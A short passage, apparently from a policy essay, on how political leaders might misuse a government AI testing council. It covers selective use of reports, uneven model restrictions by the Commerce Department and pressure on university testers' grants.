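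A president could more easily accept the council's reports and use them selectively. The Commerce Department might restrict a critic's model after a failed test and ignore the same failure by a friendly company. Publishing the results would expose this but could not stop it. A president could also threaten the research grants of universities that supply testers. Including privately funded and foreign teams would spread this risk, but foreign teams may be denied access to the most sensitive material.
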